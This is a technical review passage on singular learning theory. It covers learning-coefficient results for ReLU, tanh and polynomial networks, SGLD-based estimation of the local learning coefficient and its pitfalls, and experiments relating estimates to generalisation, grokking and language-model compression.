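Because ReLU units are not analytic, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, bound the free energy directly. They assume that a smaller ReLU network produces the true function and that the model has at least as many layers, each wide enough to contain it. If the inputs are bounded or nonnegative, the average free energy satisfies

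E[Fₙ] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU · log n + C

where S is the entropy of the true conditional distribution, C is a constant and λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the true network.

The proof describes a large set of parameters that all predict well. Surplus units have negative weights and biases, so they output zero, and their weights can vary over a fixed range without effect. Surplus layers keep their inputs positive, where a ReLU unit is linear, and the last layer undoes the linear map they apply. The number of parameters that need a precision of order 1/√n is therefore only the number of parameters in the true network.

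Suppose the true network has ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, for a total of 61 parameters including biases. A model with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about a million parameters, but its effective dimension is at most 61. For unbounded inputs of both signs, the theorem gives a weaker bound, which adds an amount (995 in this example) that grows with the width of the first hidden layer.

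Unlike these bounds for ReLU networks, the effective dimension of the tanh network keeps growing as √H. A ReLU unit can contribute nothing for every input over a region of its weights, so it need not add to the effective dimension. A tanh unit without a bias contributes nothing for every input only if its incoming or outgoing weights are exactly zero.

Aoyagi also gives a formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The formula excludes units that are inactive on all inputs, divides the rest into groups, and adds up the groups' linear-network coefficients, counting the bias as an extra input. Aoyagi concludes that ReLU networks have the same learning coefficients as linear ones, but the theorem covers only one hidden layer.

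### Polynomial networks

Networks whose units raise their input to a fixed power compute polynomials, so algebraic methods apply to them directly. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used an algorithm that computes λ exactly for two-variable polynomials to study networks that repeat the same weights in every layer and therefore have only two free parameters. They found that λ can decrease as layers are added, as it does in deep linear networks. For shallow networks, the algorithm was faster than estimating λ by sampling.

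The space of functions that a polynomial network can express may have singular points even where the network has no redundant units. Graziani shows that whether such a point lowers λ depends on how the singularity arises.

Two curves in the plane illustrate the difference. Suppose a model with one parameter w outputs the pair (w² − 1, w(w² − 1)). This curve crosses itself at the origin, which it reaches at w = 1 and w = −1. If the true output is the origin, the loss is approximately quadratic near each of these values, so λ = 1/2, as for any regular model with one parameter. The crossing doesn't lower λ because the posterior is a distribution over w, and the two values of w are separate points. Now suppose the model outputs (w², w³), and the true output is again the origin. This curve has a cusp there, where both derivatives vanish. The loss near w = 0 is approximately proportional to w⁴,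 so λ = 1/4.

Graziani's theorem applies the same distinction to networks. Let d be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the continuous symmetries. If the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has rank d at every parameter that produces the true function, then λ = d/2 and the multiplicity is 1, as at an ordinary point. If the rank is r < d at one of these parameters, and that parameter lies in the interior of the parameter space and has no redundant units, then λ is at most (d + r)/4. In one worked example, three separate families of parameters produce the same singular function, and the derivative has full rank d = 8 on all three, so λ = 4.

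Redundant units can still reduce λ sharply. The network b(ax)^r has two parameters and one symmetry, so d = 1 and λ = 1/2 when the true function is not zero. When the true function is zero, λ = 1/(2r). For r = 3, this reduces the effective dimension 2λ from 1 to 1/3.

### Limits of the exact results

Nobody has calculated the exact learning coefficient of a realistic nonlinear network, such as an image classifier or a transformer. The exact results for tanh networks cover only a single hidden layer, and the bounds for deep ReLU networks may be far above the true values. Kurumadani's open problems include deeper networks and whether the new bounds are useful for choosing models in practice. Other exact results cover different kinds of model, namely mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, some Bayesian networks and factor analysis.

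Each value also depends on an assumed true function. The linear network with two layers of weights and ten units in each layer has an effective dimension from 75 to 100, depending on the rank of the true map. The ReLU bound equals the size of a true network that nobody can specify for photographs or text. Nagayasu and Watanabe note that their bound still holds if the model contains a network whose divergence from the truth is much smaller than 1/n. A fixed network that only approximates the truth eventually fails this condition as n grows, because its divergence stays the same.

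Most of the exact formulas give the smallest coefficient on the optimal set, but training may reach a less degenerate solution, so researchers have to estimate the coefficient of a particular trained network. Lau and colleagues tested such estimates on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the true values are known.

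## Estimating the local learning coefficient of a trained network

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC of a trained network by moving its weights at random and measuring how much the training loss rises. At a highly degenerate solution many of these moves hardly change the loss, so the average rise is small. Their estimate is

λ̂(w*) = nβ · ( average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*) ), with β = 1/log n

where w* stands for the trained weights and the average runs over weights w sampled near them. Up to a constant factor, the samples follow the density

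exp( −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

The first term favours weights with a low loss. The second is a Gaussian pull towards w*, and its strength γ determines how far the samples can stray. (In this section γ always means the strength of the pull, not MacKay's effective number of parameters.)

### Why the formula recovers the coefficient

The derivation starts from the free energy of a small ball around w*, which is approximately nLₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n. Subtracting nLₙ(w*) and dividing by log n would give the LLC. This is impractical for a large network because the free energy is an integral over millions of weights and it is hard to keep a sampler inside a ball. Lau and colleagues therefore make four substitutions.

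The Gaussian pull replaces the ball. With the pull, the free energy also grows like a multiple of log n, but Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the coefficient of log n equals the LLC, under conditions on γ that they leave to future work.

As in WBIC, the estimator replaces the free energy with the posterior average of nLₙ(w) at inverse temperature β = 1/log n. The two quantities have the same terms proportional to n and to log n, but the average also has a random error. After division by log n, this error is of order √(λ/(2 log n)), or about 7 for λ = 1,000 and n = 50,000.

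The method uses the trained weights w* in place of the minimum of the population loss, so it uses the same data to find w* and to measure the loss around it. In a regular model that contains the truth, this raises the estimate by 9% of d/2 at n = 50,000, which happens to bring it to d/2. The effect could be larger in singular models, though Lau and colleagues saw no harm from it in their experiments.

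Finally, a chain of random steps replaces the exact average. The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. Starting from w*, it repeats the update

w ← w − (ε/2)·[ nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*) ] + √ε · η

Here L_B is the average loss on a small batch of examples, ε is the step size and η is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Without η, the update would be gradient descent on the loss plus the pull. The noise keeps the weights moving and is scaled so that, for small ε, the chain should settle into the density above. Choosing batches at random also adds noise, but the variance of this noise per step is proportional to ε² rather than ε, so it matters little when ε is small.

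Each sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step. The batch losses are also used to estimate the average of Lₙ(w), so only Lₙ(w*) requires a pass through all the data. Lau and colleagues discard the early part of the chain, when the loss is still rising from its starting value. In their main experiments, this is the first 90% of the chain.

One experiment tested how small batches affect the estimates for a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty units. It compared the small-batch sampler with a slower one that computes gradients on all the data and accepts or rejects each step. The two gave similar estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Both started from the same weights and used the same step size, so the agreement shows that small batches did little harm, but it doesn't show that either sampler explored enough.

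### A check on simple losses

Suppose the loss near w* is a quadratic bowl with curvatures h₁, …, h_d. The sampling density is then Gaussian, with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ) in direction i. Each direction raises the loss by half its curvature times its variance, so with perfect sampling the estimate is

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ)

If every curvature is well above γ/(nβ), each direction contributes almost 1/2 and the estimate is close to d/2. A direction with zero curvature contributes nothing. The sum is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, with γ/(nβ) as the cut-off.

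The estimator can also be correct where the curvature is zero. The loss w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at its minimum, but without the pull, nβw⁴ averages exactly 1/4, the correct value of λ. The following values are for n = 50,000, where nβ is about 4,621.

| Loss in one direction | True λ | Estimate, γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w²/2 (curvature 1) | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
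| Curvature 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.489 | 0.411 | 0.158 |
| Curvature 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.156 |

A multiplicity above 1 also lowers the estimate. For x²y² on the square from earlier, with perfect sampling and no pull, the estimate at n = 50,000 is 0.40, while the true value is 0.5. This error shrinks only as 1/log n.

### The test on deep linear networks

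To test the estimator on deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues chose the number of hidden layers and the widths at random, sampled the weights from a standard Gaussian, and reduced each weight matrix to a random lower rank with probability one half. The resulting network served as the true function. They sampled inputs uniformly between −10 and 10, computed the outputs without noise, and ran SGLD from the true weights with γ = 1.

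| Approximate parameters | Hidden layers | Widths | Examples n | Step size ε | Steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
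| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

They plotted each estimate against Aoyagi's exact value and concluded that the estimates are accurate at every size. They also plotted the relative errors but did not state an average. In a second version of the test, they first trained each network by stochastic gradient descent for 50,000 steps, then ran the sampler from the trained weights. The accuracy was not visibly worse.

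Some runs failed because the chain diverged. Lau and colleagues also had to choose the step size separately for each range of network sizes. Their advice on settings comes largely from these linear networks, so the test does not show how well it works for a nonlinear network whose coefficient is unknown.

Another weakness of the comparison, which Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*, is that Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient on the optimal set, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at a randomly chosen solution. For example, in the linear network with two 10 × 10 matrices and a true map of zero, 2λ is 75 when both matrices are zero and 100 when one is zero and the other is invertible. A perfect estimate at the second solution would therefore look a third too high. Lau and colleagues acknowledged the distinction but did not expect the coefficients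 to vary much between solutions.

### Sensitivity to γ and β

Under the quadratic formula, estimates change with γ because raising γ raises the cut-off γ/(nβ), and directions with curvature below the cut-off stop counting. If the curvatures of a network are spread evenly over several powers of ten, each tenfold increase in γ removes about the same number of directions, so the estimate falls roughly linearly with log γ. If γ is very small, the chain may drift into a different region with a lower loss. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 for chains that drift or diverge, but used 100 in some of their own experiments.

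The inverse temperature β also affects the cut-off, and it limits the step size ε. In a direction with curvature h, gradient steps overshoot further each time if ε is larger than 4/(nβh + γ). With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, so a single direction with curvature 200 restricts ε to less than 3 × 10⁻⁷. Lowering nβ to 30 would allow steps more than 2,000 times larger. The theoretically correct β can therefore make sampling unstable, or so slow that researchers choose a smaller value.

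Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used β = 30/n in their study of grokking, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much more training. Their baseline task, addition modulo 53, had about 1,124 training examples, so β = 1/log n would have made nβ about 160 instead of 30. With their γ of 5, the cut-off curvature is 0.17 for β = 30/n and 0.03 for β = 1/log n.

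With β = 30/n, the estimate also need not approach λ as the data set grows, because nβ stays constant and additional data do not bring the samples any closer to the optimal set. Hitchcock and Hoogland restate a theorem of Watanabe's for a different scaling. If β is any fixed multiple of 1/log n, the estimator, with exact sampling on a bounded region, becomes unbiased for large n.

### Step size and chain length

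Lau and colleagues consider the step size ε the most important setting. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the chain diverge. If it is too small, the chain does not settle within the available steps and the estimate is too low. They recommend choosing ε so that an accept-or-reject sampler would accept each step with an average probability of 0.90 to 0.95. The loss along the chain should also have levelled off, since even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.

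The settings they used for an image classifier, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, show how large this underestimate could be. With γ = 1, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps, a quadratic direction with curvature 1 contributes about 0.46 to the estimate, close to the correct 0.5. A direction with curvature 0.1 contributes about 0.12, and one with curvature 0.01 only about 0.01. With unlimited steps, all three would contribute at least 0.48.

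In a direction where the loss is completely flat, the noise spreads the samples to a standard deviation of about √ε times the square root of the number of steps, until the pull limits it to 1/√γ. The following table compares these two values. The last row uses the settings of Cullen and colleagues, and the other rows use those of Lau and colleagues.

| Network | γ | Step size ε | Steps | Spread at the end of the chain | Spread the pull would allow |
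|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, 100 million parameters | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.03 | 1 |
| ResNet18, photographs | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 0.02 | 1 |
| ReLU network, handwritten digits | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 400 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Small language model | 100 | 10⁻³ | 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Quadratic network, modular addition | 5 | 10⁻⁴ | 700 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

For the deep linear network and ResNet18, the pull toward w* has almost no influence, and the samples stay near w* because the chain stops early. Stopping early probably had little effect on the estimate in the deep linear test, because large inputs make the loss steep in the directions that matter to the estimate, and the samples settle quickly along them. In a network with many shallow directions, the estimate depends on when the chain stops.

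### Trained weights that are not a minimum

The definition of the LLC requires w* to be a local minimum of the population loss. Training may stop before it reaches one, and a checkpoint saved halfway through training is usually not at one. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can also keep the trained weights from being a local minimum of the loss. When Lau and colleagues used it, they trained on the loss plus the penalty but ran the sampler on the loss alone.

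If the chain settles around a point near w* whose training loss is lower than Lₙ(w*) by δ, the estimate falls by nβδ. At n = 50,000 and β = 1/log n, a gap of only 0.001 lowers it by 4.6. When nβδ is larger than the true coefficient, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for the LLC.

Estimates can be negative even at a true local minimum if the chain moves into a region with lower loss. Smaller steps or a shorter chain make this less likely, but also leave more of the neighbourhood unexplored. A stronger pull also helps, but if γ is too large, the samples mainly reflect the pull rather than the shape of the loss. In the ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues removed negative and diverged estimates by hand. They report that these were rare enough that they widened the error bars but did not change the curves.

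A positive estimate can contain the same error without looking wrong. If the true coefficient is 1,000 and the gap in loss is 0.05, the estimate is about 770.

### Gaps in the theory of the sampler

Nobody has proved that SGLD samples correctly from the posterior of a deep network. Hitchcock and Hoogland reviewed the existing convergence theorems and found that they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum, usually that it grows at most in proportion to the distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that.

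The loss w⁴ shows why the condition matters. With the ResNet18 settings and no pull, a gradient step from w leads to w·(1 − 2εnβw²). If |w| is larger than about 33, each step overshoots zero and lands further from it than the last, so the chain diverges. A local chain rarely gets that far, which may be why SGLD often works in practice, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

Bounding the parameter space might make the convergence theorems apply, but the experiments use a Gaussian pull, which does not confine the chain to a bounded region. For the same reason, the theorem showing that the estimator is unbiased for large n does not cover these experiments. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider explaining which region the chains explore in practice a central open problem.

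### A benchmark of five samplers

Without such theorems, researchers can only test samplers where the answer is known. Hitchcock and Hoogland improved on the earlier test by using the exact LLC at the chosen solution. In a linear network whose layers all have the same width, that LLC depends only on the ranks of the products of consecutive weight matrices. They constructed highly degenerate solutions, at which the LLC equals Aoyagi's minimum, in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. They also constructed more typical solutions, but only in networks of about 10,000 parameters, because finding the LLC at these solutions requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems.

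The experiments compared plain SGLD with two versions that adapt their step sizes, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, and two samplers with momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT. All five used one million examples, 50,000 steps, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n.

RMSPropSGLD keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step size by the square root of the average, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps than the others. This preconditioning addresses the main weakness of plain SGLD, in which the steepest direction limits the step size and the shallowest determines how many steps the chain needs. The noise scales with the step size, so fixed adjustments would leave the target density unchanged. Because the adjustments vary during the run, the samples are only approximately correct.

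At the highly degenerate solutions, every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. But in networks of 10 million parameters, a significant fraction of the plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, with less variation between networks, and in the larger models they also ranked pairs of networks correctly over a wider range. Their advantage was narrower at 100 million parameters than at 10 million, and less clear at 100,000.

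Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because its failures are obvious. When its step size is too large, the loss along the chain spikes and the estimates exceed d/2, the theoretical maximum, by orders of magnitude. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually, so a researcher who does not know the true value may not notice.

Both adaptive samplers systematically overestimated the LLC at typical solutions, which weakens the case for them. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the LLC at highly degenerate ones. SGHMC and SGNHT did best across both kinds of solution, though the comparison was possible only in small networks. Because its error depends on how degenerate the solution is, plain SGLD could exaggerate the difference in LLC between a typical solution and a more degenerate one.

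Linear networks also have a limited kind of degeneracy, because their effective dimension always equals the number of independent conditions that the optimal set imposes on nearby weights. In general this number is only an upper bound. For the loss x²y⁴, each line of the optimal set imposes one condition, but the effective dimension is 1/2. A sampler that does well on the benchmark may still fail at minima like those of x²y⁴.

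Preconditioning also helps with rescaled ReLU networks. Rescaling leaves the exact LLC unchanged but can force plain SGLD to take much smaller steps. Lau and colleagues rescaled layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude and found that the preconditioned estimate stayed the same up to sampling error. They set the preconditioning by hand from the known scaling factor, but in practice the sampler would have to learn it.

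### Refined coefficients for parts of a network or of the data

An LLC estimate is a single number for a whole network. One variant restricts the estimate to a particular component of the network, and another restricts it to a particular kind of data.

The weight-refined LLC is the learning coefficient of the loss as a function of only some of the weights, with the others frozen at their trained values. The chosen weights might be those of one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. To estimate the weight-refined LLC, a researcher applies the sampler's updates only to the chosen weights and otherwise uses the same formula.

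The data-refined LLC uses a different data set from the training set, such as code for a model trained on general text. The loss on the new data replaces Lₙ in the sampling density and in the measured rise. The trained weights may not be a minimum of that loss, so negative estimates are a greater concern. A researcher can also combine the two variants to study one component on one kind of data.

Weight-refined coefficients do not always add up to the LLC of the whole network. For the loss x² + y², the coefficients of x and y are 1/2 each, and they add up to the LLC of 1. For (x + y)², they are also 1/2 each, but the LLC is only 1/2 because the loss depends only on the sum x + y. For x²y² at the origin, each coefficient is zero because changing one parameter alone never changes the loss, but the LLC is 1/2. A low value for one attention head therefore does not mean that the head is unnecessary.

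Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated weight-refined coefficients for attention heads in a small four-layer language model, using four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves over training than plain SGLD, and the loss along its chains had fewer spikes. The true coefficients are unknown, so the experiment tested the stability of the estimates but not their accuracy.

### Which comparisons are defensible

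Except in the few models whose coefficients are known, an estimate's absolute value means little without the settings used to obtain it. Lau and colleagues obtained estimates on the order of 1,000 for a ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters trained on handwritten digits, using γ = 100 and chains of 400 steps. A longer chain or a smaller γ could let shallower directions contribute more, and nobody knows the true value. Comparing this estimate with one from another paper that used a different γ, β or step size would be misleading.

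It is more defensible to compare checkpoints of one training run, or networks that differ in only one respect, using identical sampler settings throughout. Lau and colleagues chose their ResNet18 settings in a calibration run for each set of experiments, applied them to every checkpoint in the set, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Cullen and colleagues also fixed their settings across runs. They interpreted absolute values only up to a scale that depends on the estimator, and tested whether the estimates change with network size and task size as their theory predicts.

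Even with identical settings, differences in curvature can distort comparisons between estimates. For example, two quadratic minima with the same number of parameters have the same LLC even if one has curvature 1 in every direction and the other has curvature 0.1. With the ResNet18 settings, however, the estimate for the steeper minimum would be about four times as high. Likewise, the estimate could fall during training because the loss became less steep rather than because the solution became more degenerate. Repeating the comparison with longer chains and several values of γ helps to separate the two explanations, because differences that come only from curvature should shrink as the chain lengthens and γ decreases.

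## Whether a lower learning coefficient means a simpler network that generalises better

For a Bayesian learner, the λ/n law relates the learning coefficient λ to the error on new data. In this law, λ is the coefficient at the parameters with the lowest population loss, and a network that has only memorised its training data is not among them. Around such a network, the sampling estimate describes the shape of the training loss, and the λ/n law cannot be used to predict test accuracy from that estimate. Researchers have therefore looked for the connection in experiments.

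### Image classifiers trained with different settings

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and changed one training setting at a time. One such setting was momentum, which carries part of each gradient step into the next.

| Setting varied | Values | Other settings | Training steps | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 | 307 |
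| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, …, 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 | 32 to 2,048 |
| Momentum | 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 | 205 |

Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish between them. The learning-rate and batch-size results were very similar when they repeated those runs with a momentum of 0.9. A stronger penalty on large weights was also associated with lower LLC estimates.

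This is a correlation across a few chosen settings, and a high learning rate could raise the accuracy and lower the estimate through separate mechanisms. One possible mechanism involves curvature. Gradient descent without momentum is unstable in directions with curvature above 10 at a learning rate of 0.2, and above 400 at 0.005. That limit alone would hardly change the estimate, because with these sampler settings every direction with curvature well above 1 contributes about 0.5. Differences among the shallower directions affect the estimate more.

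Cross-entropy, the loss in these experiments, can easily produce such differences. If a two-class classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1 − q, then for small q its loss and the curvature of the loss with respect to its output score are both about q. If further training reduces the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001, this curvature falls by a factor of about 100, although the network classifies every image as before. Two runs with almost no training loss could therefore have different estimates merely because one network is more confident. Unequal exposure to the data also complicates the batch-size comparison, because after 100,000 steps the runs with batches of 1,024 had seen each image 64 times as often as those with batches of 16.

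A test of whether the estimated learning coefficient predicts generalisation would compare many networks and measure how well the estimate ranks them. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) has a suitable design. The study fixes the dataset, architecture and training algorithm, varies the other settings, and keeps only networks with a low training loss. For each network it records the generalisation gap, the test loss minus the training loss. It counts how often a pair of measures, one of sharpness and one of complexity, orders the gaps wrongly, and fits a linear regression to see how much of the variation in the gaps the pair explains.

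*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) ranks sharpness measures by their Kendall correlation with the generalisation gap, which reflects how often the measure and the gap put a pair of networks in the same order. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, a measure based on Rényi entropy did better than the alternatives, but the comparison sets its adjustable parameter to the value with the highest correlation, which gives it an advantage. Lau and colleagues could have ranked the LLC estimate in a similar way using their ResNet-18 runs, but they plot their results over training and do not measure how well the estimate predicts accuracy.

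Another of their experiments compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with entropy-SGD, an optimiser that tries to minimise the free energy around the current weights. Over 80 repetitions on handwritten digits, entropy-SGD found solutions with lower estimated learning coefficients. The estimator is derived from the same free energy, so this result shows that the estimator responds to the right quantity, but it is not evidence about generalisation.

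### Modular addition

In addition modulo p, the sum starts again from zero when it reaches p, as hours do on a clock. A network can memorise the p² possible sums, in which case the amount it must store grows roughly like p². It can also place the p numbers around circles and add them as angles. This takes only a few coordinates per number, so the amount to store grows like p.

In 2023, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob tested whether LLC estimates reflect this difference. They trained networks with one hidden layer on modular addition for a range of primes p and averaged the estimates over five runs. Among networks that generalised, the estimate grew linearly in p, with a slope about twice the theoretical value for a network with a single circular arrangement, or circuit.

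For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on random commutative operations, which it could only memorise. For these networks, the estimate grew roughly quadratically with p up to p = 25. The fit became worse between 25 and 40, possibly because the networks were too small to memorise so many answers.

The estimate also seemed insensitive to redundant structure. For the largest prime, the number of circuits varied from four to seven across runs, but the estimates stayed within about 10% of one another. Larger networks had slightly higher estimates, but the estimates grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

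The agreement with the expected scaling is encouraging because the exact coefficients of such networks had not previously been used to choose tasks for the estimator. However, the generalising and memorising networks learned different operations, so the result shows that the estimate distinguishes a structured task from a random one, but not whether it can identify the better of two networks trained on the same data. The two sets of results also overlap only for p between 23 and 25, because the memorising networks worked reliably only for small p.

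Panickssery and Vaintrob also applied the estimator during training. With a modified sampler that moved only at right angles to the gradient, the estimates followed the loss on held-out data, even though the sampler used only training data. The training loss was falling over the same period, which could also have changed the estimates.

### Estimates during grokking

Grokking allows a closer comparison, since the same network first memorises and later generalises on unchanged training data. Cullen and colleagues tracked LLC estimates through this process in networks with squared activations and 1,024 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 53. They averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

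The estimate rose to a peak and then fell. As it fell, training accuracy barely changed, while validation accuracy, measured on held-out sums, rose sharply. Cullen and colleagues saw similar curves when they changed p, the width, the learning rate or the weight decay. Runs with higher learning rates had lower peaks and a smaller gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over the run. The researchers interpret grokking as a move from a memorising region with a high LLC to a generalising region with a lower one, but stress that the theory does not derive the behaviour of gradient descent.

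They also compared the LLC estimate with the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. Both measures peaked before generalisation and then fell. They diverged only after training and validation accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC estimate continued to fall towards a plateau and the trace began to rise. The two measures therefore contain different information, but the comparison does not show that the LLC estimate is the better predictor of the change in accuracy, because they moved together during that change.

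Another result fits the theory less well. With p fixed, the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units K, although networks of every width eventually generalised. If they had all found the same structured solution and left the extra units idle, the coefficient should have changed much less. Cullen and colleagues conclude that wider networks use their additional units. They derived a formula for the late solution that also grows linearly in K and p,

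λ = K(3p − 1)/2

but the number of parameters, 3pK, grows linearly in both as well. The fitted lines therefore cannot show that the estimate measures anything more specific than network size.

Their formulas also do not support the idea that generalising solutions have a lower λ. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is 80,896 for the late solution and between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or about 2,783 and 27,136, for a memorising solution. The memorising solution's value is lower, but the two are not comparable because its calculation freezes the hidden weights and counts only the output weights.

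The late value is also too high for this task. It implies an effective dimension of 161,792, the parameter count minus one rescaling for each hidden unit. A complete table of the task contains 53 × 53 answers with 53 output values each. Under the paper's regularity assumptions, each value can add at most one to the effective dimension, so the effective dimension can be at most 148,877. Cullen and colleagues call the formula a generic reference value that trained networks may fall below. The evidence for a lower coefficient after grokking therefore comes from the estimates.

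In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) asked whether the theory can predict how long grokking takes. The hypothesis was that the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy, an idea adapted from Arrhenius, who related the speed of a chemical reaction to an energy barrier. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The analysis used only these, with one estimate from before each transition and one from after.

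The fit was weak, with a low R² (the share of variation that the line explains), and its direction is hard to interpret. The paper defines the change as free energy before the transition minus free energy after it. By the printed formula, the logarithm of the time should rise with this difference, but the fitted line falls. The line agrees with the hypothesis if the difference is instead after minus before, as the paper's remark that it is negative suggests. Even then, the free energies of the start and end points do not determine the height of a barrier between them, and Lakkapragada lists measuring such barriers as an open problem.

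In a second test, Lakkapragada used 60 very small networks that learn to store more features than they have dimensions. The sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect the transitions, so Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

A lower LLC estimate can go with worse generalisation when the models compared have different architectures. In a footnote, Lakkapragada describes a regression task with sine functions in which a wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower estimate than a linear model that used sine and cosine features and generalised. The two models have different parameters, so their estimates partly reflect how each model represents functions.

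The polynomial regression results in the same paper are a reason for caution about treating low estimates of λ as evidence of degeneracy. A polynomial of degree k has k + 1 coefficients, and enough distinct inputs determine them uniquely, so λ should be (k + 1)/2. The estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs creates singularities because different polynomials can then agree, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

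A likelier explanation is that high powers of small numbers are tiny. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the curvature of the squared-error loss with respect to the coefficient of x¹⁰ is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so this direction would be practically flat to a sampler. Lakkapragada also used 500 data points and degrees up to about 1,000. Above degree 499, the training loss has exactly flat directions, but they come from a shortage of data and are not evidence about the population loss.

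### Compression of language models

Compression offers a different way to test whether λ measures complexity. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) starts from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit n examples to a receiver who knows the network architecture but not the weights. The first part of the message identifies one of the distributions that the network can produce, and the second part uses that distribution to encode the examples, with shorter codes for more probable ones. The question is how much longer this message is than one based on the true distribution.

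The sender and receiver first agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution in the model lies within a divergence ε of one on the list. They give each a codeword of length

log( total parameter volume / volume of parameters within ε of the distribution )

so distributions that many parameters produce get short codewords. A small ε makes the first part of the message longer, because the volume in the denominator shrinks. A large ε makes the second part longer, because the chosen distribution fits the data less well. The best ε is of order 1/n. A finer list would specify details that n examples cannot establish. By the volume law, the total excess length is then

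λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

apart from a bounded random term. This is the penalty in the free energy formula. The proof assumes independent examples from a finite set of possibilities and a model that contains the true distribution.

A less formal argument applies this to quantisation, the practical technique of rounding each weight to a grid. If the grid has spacing h, each of its cells has a volume of order h^d for a network with d weights. Urdshals and colleagues require this volume to be no larger than the low-loss volume V(ε), where ε is now the acceptable increase in loss. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the number of bits per weight is then

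b = (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

A grid cell may not fit inside the low-loss set even when its volume is no larger. For K(x, y) = x² and ε = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives about 5 bits per weight, but the low-loss set is a narrow strip, and a grid with the same spacing in both directions needs about 10 bits per weight to place x accurately enough. A code that used 10 bits for x and none for y would match the formula's total, but the experiments quantise every weight on the same grid.

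Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, which have checkpoints available from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of grid levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5, and compared it with an LLC estimate. Over a large part of training, a straight line fitted the relation with an R² of 0.98 for each of the main models, though they excluded some checkpoints from the fits. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates also tended to be harder to compress by other methods, such as replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones.

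The experiment tests the trend that the formula predicts, but not the predicted number of bits. For ε = 0.5, the formula gives λ/d bits per weight, at most half a bit, while even a two-level grid needs one bit. The formula also predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, rises linearly with λ. The paper describes its linear fit in terms of both bits and levels, and over a narrow range either could look straight.

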